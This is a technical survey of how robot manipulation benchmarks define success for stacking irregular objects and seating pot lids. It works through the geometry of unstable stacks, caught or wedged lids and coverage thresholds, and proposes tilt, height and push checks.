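| 1 | red object has slanted sides that slip out of the grip; blue one has a small top and rolls | 36.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 31.3% |
| 2 | blue object has sloping sides, and the robot may have to turn it over first | 23.0% | 48.8% | 68.3% | 41.3% |
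| 3 | long red object has to balance on a slanted blue one | 34.4% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 42.0% |
| 4 | two rectangular blocks, whose centres have to line up | 84.9% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| 5 | ten-sided red object rolls off easily | 77.6% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| Average | | 51.2% | 67.9% | 81.6% | 55.6% |

The scripted agent roughly tests a simple keypoint target. It uses the position of each object's centroid (geometric centre) but not its shape or orientation. It grips the red object, moves it to a point above the blue object's centroid and lets go. It succeeded in most attempts with Triplets 4 and 5, but in only about a third or fewer with the others. Not all of those failures were unstable placements, since Triplet 1 is also hard to grasp and Triplet 2 may need preparation before stacking.

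The last column shows how much the learned skill depended on familiar objects. An agent that had practised only on other shapes did nearly as well on Triplets 4 and 5, but much worse on Triplets 1 to 3.

### What the reward counts as a stack

Lee and colleagues remark that everyone can picture a stack, but that it is "surprisingly difficult to define" one for many different shapes. On the real robots, their reward is 1 if three conditions hold and 0 otherwise:

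$$z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{bottom}} > 2.5\ \text{cm}$$

$$\lVert (x,y)_{\text{top}} - (x,y)_{\text{bottom}} \rVert < 3\ \text{cm}$$

$$f < 30$$

The coordinates give the positions of the two centroids, and $f$ is the gripper reading, which runs from 0 (fully open) to 255 (closed). The red object's centroid must be more than 2.5 cm above the blue one's and less than 3 cm to the side of it, with the gripper open. The height has no upper limit because the red object in Triplet 3 is 15 cm long and can stand on end.

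An attempt succeeds only if the reward is 1 at the end of the 20 seconds. Lee and colleagues chose this rule so that a stack that forms briefly and then falls does not count.

Suppose the blue block is 5 cm wide and the red object is a uniform bar, 15 cm long and 2.5 cm thick, lying across it with its centroid 2.8 cm off centre. The offset is within the 3 cm limit, but the block's edge is only 2.5 cm from its centre, so the bar topples. If the bar starts at rest and doesn't slip, it meets all three conditions for about 0.15 seconds, or three control steps, before its centroid moves past the limit. A benchmark that stopped at the first success, as LIBERO does, would count this as a stack. Under the end-of-episode rule, it counts only if the episode ends during those 0.15 seconds.

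The end-of-episode rule doesn't help if the green block holds up the bar, as the distractor did in the earlier block example. If the green block is as tall as the blue block and stands 1 cm beyond the blue block's edge, the bar rests on both and the reward at the end is still 1.

The reward can also reject stable stacks. If a red block's centroid is 3.5 cm off centre on a blue block 10 cm wide, the centroid is still 1.5 cm inside the edge, but the offset exceeds the limit. Two flat tiles, each 2 cm thick, are stable when one lies squarely on the other, but the reward rejects the stack because their centroids are only 2 cm apart in height. For the rectangular blocks of Triplet 4, Lee and colleagues say that the main difficulty is lining up the centroids, because a successful stack requires it. At least part of that difficulty comes from the scoring rule rather than the physics.

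These errors arise because the rule uses one point per object. The cameras track each object by colour and estimate its centroid but not its orientation, so the software can't locate the contact area. In simulation, where contacts are available, Lee and colleagues allow an offset of up to 5 cm but also require the red object to touch the blue one and not to touch the robot or the basket. That rule would still accept the bar that rests partly on the green block, since it doesn't forbid contact with the green object.

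### What has happened on the benchmark since

Another DeepMind team raised the average success rate to 96%, with between 95% and 98% on every triplet (Lampe, Abdolmaleki et al., 2023, *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*). The team trained its agent on about 400,000 attempts by real robots, without simulated data or human demonstrations. The agent practised with the same five triplets used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would stack unfamiliar objects.

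Their success rule was also stricter. At the end of the episode, the gripper had to be at least 10 cm from the red object's centre of mass, so an object still leaning on an open finger would normally fail. The rule also imposed a short wait, because the gripper in the 2021 setup could rise at no more than 7 cm per second and needed about 1.4 seconds to climb 10 cm. The bar in the example would have fallen in that time.

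Force sensing mattered most for Triplet 2. The robot sometimes has to push the blue object against the side of the basket to turn it over, but an attempt ends if the wrist sensor registers too much force. After the first round of training on recorded attempts, the agent succeeded in 78% of attempts with force readings and 43% without them. The share of attempts that ended early fell from 30.2% to 5.6%. Here the force readings helped the robot prepare the support before stacking, whereas Lerner and colleagues used such readings to find where a held object touched its support.

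### Predicting stability from a picture

A robot that has only a camera image can't calculate the combined centre of mass directly. Groth and colleagues tested whether a neural network could judge from the image alone whether a stack would stand. They simulated 20,000 stacks of two to six objects and rendered each from 16 angles. About half of the stacks contained only cubes, and the rest mixed boxes, cylinders and balls. Half of all stacks were unstable, either because an object lay on a curved surface or because a centre of mass wasn't above its support.

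| Training data | Simulated stacks of all shapes | Photographs of real block towers |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes only | 76.2% correct | 73.2% correct |
| Mixed shapes | 84.9% correct | about 65% correct |

The network trained only on cubes did better on the simulated stacks than guessing, which would get about half of them right, so it had learned something that carried over to other shapes. The photographs showed only cubes, and the cube-trained network did better on them.

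The cube-trained network did much worse when it guided tower building. In a simulation without a robot arm, the software took objects from a pool of 12 and released each one just above the position the network rated most stable, until the tower fell or no usable objects remained. The network trained on mixed shapes produced taller towers in all three tests (cubes, boxes and mixed shapes), and some towers used all 12 cubes or boxes. The cube-trained network did reasonably well on cubes but largely failed on varied shapes.

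The search may explain part of this difference, because looking for the highest score tends to find positions that the network scores too highly. A single bad placement can also bring down the whole tower. Accuracy on a fixed set of images therefore overstates how useful a predictor is for choosing placements.

Groth and colleagues also examined which part of the image the network relied on by blurring one small patch at a time and recording where this changed the prediction most. In 79.9% of the unstable stacks, that place was in the area around the faulty object and the first object to fall. A random point on the tower would fall inside that area 59% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

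The network could also help place counterweights. Groth and colleagues froze an unstable T-shaped stack in the simulator and had the software add an object on top. In most runs the stack then stayed up, which it would not have done if the new object had been centred on the one below.

All these stacks consist of solid objects of uniform density, so the centre of mass can be determined from their shape, which isn't possible with a half-full carton. Groth and colleagues also discarded stacks for which the simulator and their formula gave different results, which probably removed some of the most finely balanced cases.

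### Towers built in 2026

Robots can now build towers from pieces much more awkward than cubes. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that writes robot programs had to take apart and rebuild a tower of seven pieces from Bandu, the game that Ota and colleagues used in their contact tests. One piece, a knob, had to fit into an opening with a clearance of about 1 mm.

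The agent worked for about six hours and revised its program after each failure, with occasional help from an operator. In the last cycle, the program rebuilt the whole tower in 663 seconds without help. It measured the height at which each piece came to rest, since a piece that has missed its seat usually sits too high. It also used two cameras to check that the urn, one of the less steady pieces, was upright, and it compared the finished tower with the original. This single complete run with familiar pieces shows that the robot can build the tower, but not how reliably.

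Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMem*, studied the order in which to stack five irregular balance stones. A vision-language model chose the order, and a separate motion planner moved the arm. The model could store and reuse rules it had derived from earlier attempts, such as using the largest high-friction stone as the base. The test used stones new to the model.

| Rules from earlier stones | Learning during the test | Successful towers |
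|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 of 10 |
| no | yes | 7 of 10 |
| yes | no | 8 of 10 |
| yes | yes | 9 of 10 |

The score rewarded height and penalised collapses. With ten trials per row, the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The larger gap between 4 and 9 suggests that experience with real stones helps.

### How recent stacking tests judge success

Some recent tests require the placed object to stay stable for a set time. In *GeoMind* (2026), a robot already holding a cube must release it on a red block. The cube must end up within 1 cm of its target and stay stable for one second. Both limits suit a small cube, which falls quickly if it is unstable.

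Others rely on a description of the final state. The cube-stacking task in *RoboColosseum* requires a stable stack of three cubes in the correct order within 30 seconds. An attempt scores 3 out of 4 if the last cube is on or above the second but the stack is incomplete or unstable. As with the mug on the coaster, a score of 3 doesn't show whether the robot had let go.

In a four-block task from *RobotWorld*, a simulator checks the order of the blocks with a default tolerance of 1 cm. The model Astra completed one recorded run in about 42 simulated seconds. The later of the two published images was taken before the last gripper command, so it doesn't show whether the tower stood by itself.

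When a stack has several layers, the check also has to cover the objects the robot placed earlier. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a real-world benchmark, has a robot stack three plastic baskets and awards points for each one. If a later action makes the stack collapse or pushes a basket far out of line, the robot loses the points for the affected placements. In a trial from *RecastVLA* (2026), a stack did collapse after about half a minute, and the robot had to start placing blocks again. The trial notes list instability and contact with the arm as typical causes.

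*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) checks whether the lower object has moved. After each placement, the simulator runs until the scene stops changing. The upper object must then be touching the lower one, above it and close to it horizontally, and the lower object must not have moved or turned beyond set limits. This catches a slanted block that shifts under its load, which the RGB-Stacking reward could miss because it compares the two objects only with each other.

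When an object rests on two others, the spacing between those two also matters. In a paper-cup task from *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), the robot sets three cups side by side and places two more over the gaps between them. All five must remain standing after the grippers withdraw. If two adjacent lower cups are too far apart, no position for the cup above them will work, however carefully the robot releases it.

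A strict alignment rule can lead a robot to take apart a stack it has already built. A tower task in *HexaShell* (2026) gives a full score of 100 only if every layer is centred and both arms are back in their starting poses. In one attempt, the AI agent had stacked all eight pieces and returned both arms by step 635 of 1,050, but the task did not register success, probably because a layer was off centre. The agent turned one piece, then took apart the top of the tower to try a different arrangement. It finished with a score of 10.

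A test can also measure how stable a stack is. *A Robust Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning* (2025) tilts the support in simulation until the object tips, and records the angle. Two 5 cm cubes stacked squarely tip at about 27 degrees, if friction keeps them from sliding first. If the upper cube is 2 cm off centre, it tips at about 11 degrees. Both stacks stand on a level table and meet the height and offset limits of RGB-Stacking.

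## Putting a lid on a pot

A crooked lid can pass most of the checks described so far because it is at rest, it hasn't fallen, and the pot carries all of its weight. But it leaves a gap for steam and may slide off when someone moves the pot. The task is complete only if the lid is seated, meaning that it rests on the intended surfaces and fits as intended.

### How the lip fits the rim

A typical pot lid is a disc with a lip, a ring on its underside that is slightly narrower than the pot's opening. When the lid is seated, the lip is inside the opening and the edge of the disc rests on the rim all the way round. The clearance is the opening's diameter minus the lip's. If the opening is 200 mm wide and the lip is 198 mm wide, the clearance is 2 mm, so the lid can be at most 1 mm off centre. If it is further off, part of the lip lands on top of the rim.

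Suppose the lip is 5 mm deep and just catches the rim on one side, while the disc's edge rests on the rim on the other. The lid then tilts by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{5}{200} \approx 1.4°$$

and its centre rises by half the depth of the lip, or 2.5 mm. A keypoint test that allows the lid's centre to be 1 cm from its target passes this lid easily. kPAM's orientation cost doesn't help either, since it comes to only about 0.0000001 on its scale of 0 to 4.

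The lid is also quite steady in this position. If it is 2 mm off centre, its lip crosses the inner edge of the rim at two places, about 120 degrees apart. These two places and the low side of the disc support the lid at three points, with a tilt of 1.9 degrees.

### Why some lids drop in and others wedge

On a flat rim, only friction keeps a shallow lip from sliding into place. If the lid weighs 600 g and the friction coefficient is 0.3, a horizontal push of about 1.8 N moves it. The push should go from the raised side towards the low side, where the lip is already inside the opening and the pot's wall stops the lid at the right place. The raised side then has the full 2 mm of clearance and drops in.

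If the inner edge of the rim is rounded, the lid may not need a push. Each side carries about half the weight, so the raised side slides down the curve where the slope is more than twice the friction angle, or about 33 degrees for a friction coefficient of 0.3.

This works only if the tilted lip fits through the opening. As the raised side swings down, the lip's greatest width is the diagonal from its top on the low side to its bottom on the raised side. For a lip of diameter $d$ and depth $h$ and an opening of diameter $D$, the condition is

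$$\sqrt{d^2 + h^2} < D$$

The pot lid's diagonal is 198.06 mm, so it clears the 200 mm opening with almost 2 mm to spare.

Teapot lids often have a deeper lip to keep them from falling out during pouring. A lip 60 mm wide and 15 mm deep has a diagonal of 61.8 mm, so it can't swing into a 61 mm opening and has to go in almost level. If a robot lowers the lid at a tilt of 5 degrees, the lip touches both walls when it is about 14 mm deep, just short of its seat.

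Friction can then hold the lid there. The forces at the two contacts can cancel each other if the line between the contacts lies inside both friction cones. For a lip inserted to a depth $\ell$, this requires

$$\mu \ge \frac{\ell}{d}$$

which is about 0.24 here. Ceramic with a coefficient of 0.4, the value in DCAP's material library, is rough enough for the lid to wedge. Pressing harder can make matters worse, because it can squeeze the two contacts together.

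### What 70% coverage allows

One way to judge a lid is to measure how much of the opening it covers. For a flat round lid exactly as wide as the opening, with radius $R$ and shifted sideways by $s$, the covered fraction is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arccos x - x\sqrt{1-x^2}\right), \qquad x = \frac{s}{2R}$$

With a 20 cm opening, the lid still covers 70% when it is about 4.8 cm off centre. It lies level on one side of the rim, with its centre of mass 2.4 cm from the line where it would tip into the pot, and stays in place, leaving a gap up to 4.8 cm wide. A coverage limit wouldn't reject the crooked lid from the first example either, because that lid covers almost the whole opening.

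*AxisGuide* (Jang, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies on putting a lid on a real pot. Its method helps a policy relate camera images to arm movements by drawing three arrows from the gripper's position in each image, showing the directions of the arm's x, y and z axes. The policy receives this drawing as extra input. The team trained each policy on 50 demonstrations and tested it in 30 trials of 16 seconds each, with the pot in slightly different places. A trial succeeded if the robot grasped the lid's handle accurately and the lid was "seated on the pot covering at least 70% of the opening area".

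| Policy input | One camera | Two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 33% | 37% |
| Images and camera position (KYC) | 40% | – |
| Images and AxisGuide arrows | 40% | 53% |

With two cameras, the robot succeeded 11 times without the arrows and 16 times with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Closing the pot was much harder than the other two tasks in that set-up. With the arrows, the robot put a grape on a plate in 97% of trials and turned a pot upright in 93%.

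Jang and colleagues don't define "seated". A lid with its lip inside the opening covers all of it, so a 70% limit matters only if "seated" allows a looser fit. They also don't break down the failures by cause, so the 14 in the best condition could include poor grasps, lids that missed the pot and lids that caught on the rim. Because the criterion includes the grasp, even a properly seated lid could count as a failure.

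### Lids in other experiments

A keypoint target for a lid usually puts the centre of the lid above the centre of the opening and lines up their axes. *OmniManip* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to choose such points and directions in each object's own coordinate frame, then constrains the distance between the points and the angle between the directions.

Before the arm moves, the software renders the planned arrangement and the model judges the picture. If the direction looks slightly wrong, the software tries six nearby ones. During the movement, the system tracks the objects' poses, so it can correct for a lid that shifts in the gripper.

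OmniManip fitted a lid onto a teapot in 5 of 10 trials, its lowest score on six rigid-object tasks. Without the rendering check, it succeeded in 3 of 10. ReKep also succeeded in 3, and two other methods succeeded in 2 and 0. The main results don't separate lids that missed the opening from lids that caught or wedged. A distance and an angle can describe the seated pose exactly, but the teapot lid in the example above has to be within a few degrees of the correct angle before its lip goes in.

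In *LEGATO* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2024), people demonstrated putting a lid on a pot with a handheld gripper, and a robot arm later held the same gripper and imitated them. The robot closed the pot in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 13 of 20 for putting a cup on a shelf and 14 of 20 for moving a ladle. The only stated criterion for success is that the robot reaches the designated goal within a time limit. The 80% success rate with the lid is higher than AxisGuide's 53%, but the two can't be compared directly because the pots and the success criteria differed.

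*Learning Part-Aware Dense 3D Feature Field for Generalizable Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) comes closest to describing how to seat a lid, in a task with a kettle. The robot must align the lid with the opening, place it and press down until it is "securely seated". The paper's policy, PADP, recognises functional parts such as handles in 3D camera data. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with familiar objects and 5 of 10 with new ones, while the best competing method succeeded in 4 and 2.

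Across all four methods, the same robot took the lid off a pot in 43 of 80 trials but put the kettle lid on in only 22 of 80. The comparison is rough because the objects differed, but removing a lid doesn't require fitting it into anything. Screw lids also require matching the threads. Closing a jar was the hardest of six simulated tasks for all the methods tested, and PADP succeeded in at most 30% of attempts.

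Opening a lid is also easier to check. In the laboratory benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a water bath counts as open once its lid has moved more than 30 cm sideways and 10 cm up for 0.3 seconds. A 5 mm error hardly affects that check, but it determines whether a pot lid is seated.

Some benchmarks describe the lid's final state with a single word. The cooking task in *Mind2Act World* (2026) requires the pot to be "covered", while its plate-rack task specifies the three supports that must hold each plate. *RoboValue* (2026), which tests models that estimate a robot's progress, lists covering a pot and covering a steamer as subtasks.

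Large keypoint studies may not include lids. *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning* (Lips, Moletta and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 real trials with shoes, mugs, bottles, pens and computer mice. In the main comparison, keypoint policies succeeded in 75% of trials, against 47% for a policy that used ordinary colour images. Two of the paper's rules for choosing keypoints conflict on a lid, where the contact that matters is at the border. One rule puts a keypoint near any contact that matters to the task, and the other keeps keypoints away from the object's borders.

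### Checks for a seated lid

No single measurement rules out every bad fit. The table shows four checks applied to the examples above and to a lid whose lip is slightly too wide for the pot.

| State of the lid | Tilt | Height of centre above seated position | Opening covered | Response to a gentle sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated | 0° | 0 mm | 100% | stops within 2 mm |
| Lip caught on one side | 1.4° | 2.5 mm | nearly 100% | drops in or slides further off |
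| Lip too wide, resting on the rim | 0° | 5 mm | 100% | slides |
| Flat lid, 4.8 cm off centre | 0° | 0 mm | 70% | slides |
| Teapot lid, wedged | 5° | about 3.5 mm | nearly 100% | stays stuck |

**Tilt and height.** A camera can measure the height of the lid's edge above the pot's rim at three evenly spaced points. If a 5 mm lip catches on one side, at least one of these points is 3.75 mm or more too high, wherever the catch is, so a limit of 2 mm detects it. With a random error of 1 mm per reading, the calculated tilt is off by about 0.5 degrees in each direction. That is large compared with the caught lid's tilt of 1.4 degrees, but averaging ten independent readings at each point reduces the error to about 0.15 degrees. The robot should measure from the rim rather than the table, because an error in the pot's assumed height would shift all three readings.

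**Sideways push.** The push must overcome the lid's friction without moving the pot. With a 600 g lid, a 1.5 kg pot and a friction coefficient of 0.3 at both contacts, the lid slides at 1.8 N and the pot at about 6 N, so a 4 N limit leaves a margin above the first force and below the second. If the lid stops within the clearance when pushed in two perpendicular directions, its lip is probably inside the opening. A wedged lid also stops, so the robot still needs the height check. A flat lid has no lip to stop it, so only its position shows whether it closes the pot.

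The wrist sensor can detect a bad fit while the robot lowers the lid, before release. A lip that lands on the rim makes contact 5 mm above the height at which the disc should touch. The contact is also on one side, so a 5 N force at the edge produces a torque of about 0.5 N·m around the lid's centre. This is far larger than the torques that Lerner and colleagues had to measure for their pucks, and its direction shows which side has caught. A lid that is too wide produces almost no torque but still makes contact too early.

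### Getting the lid to seat

The correction depends on why the lid is too high. If a shallow lip has caught, the robot should stop pressing and slide the lid towards its low side until the wall stops it. Pressing down with 10 N during the slide would raise the friction from 1.8 N to about 4.8 N, so a push limited to 4 N would no longer move the lid. The robot can also place the lid this way from the start, by putting one side of the lip into the opening, sliding it against the wall and lowering the other side.

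The robot should lift a wedged lid until it is clear of both walls, level it and lower it straight down again. If a lid rests level but too high, its lip may be wider than the opening. In that case moving it around won't help, and the robot should check whether it has the right lid.

Pressing down suits a lid with a rubber seal or a tight fit, provided the lip has already entered the opening all the way round. The kettle task ends with such a press, but its results don't show how many lids the press seated. The other corrections are supported mainly by geometry, because the lid experiments above give overall success rates and don't test these motions separately. A useful trial would start with lids deliberately caught or wedged and count how many each motion seats.
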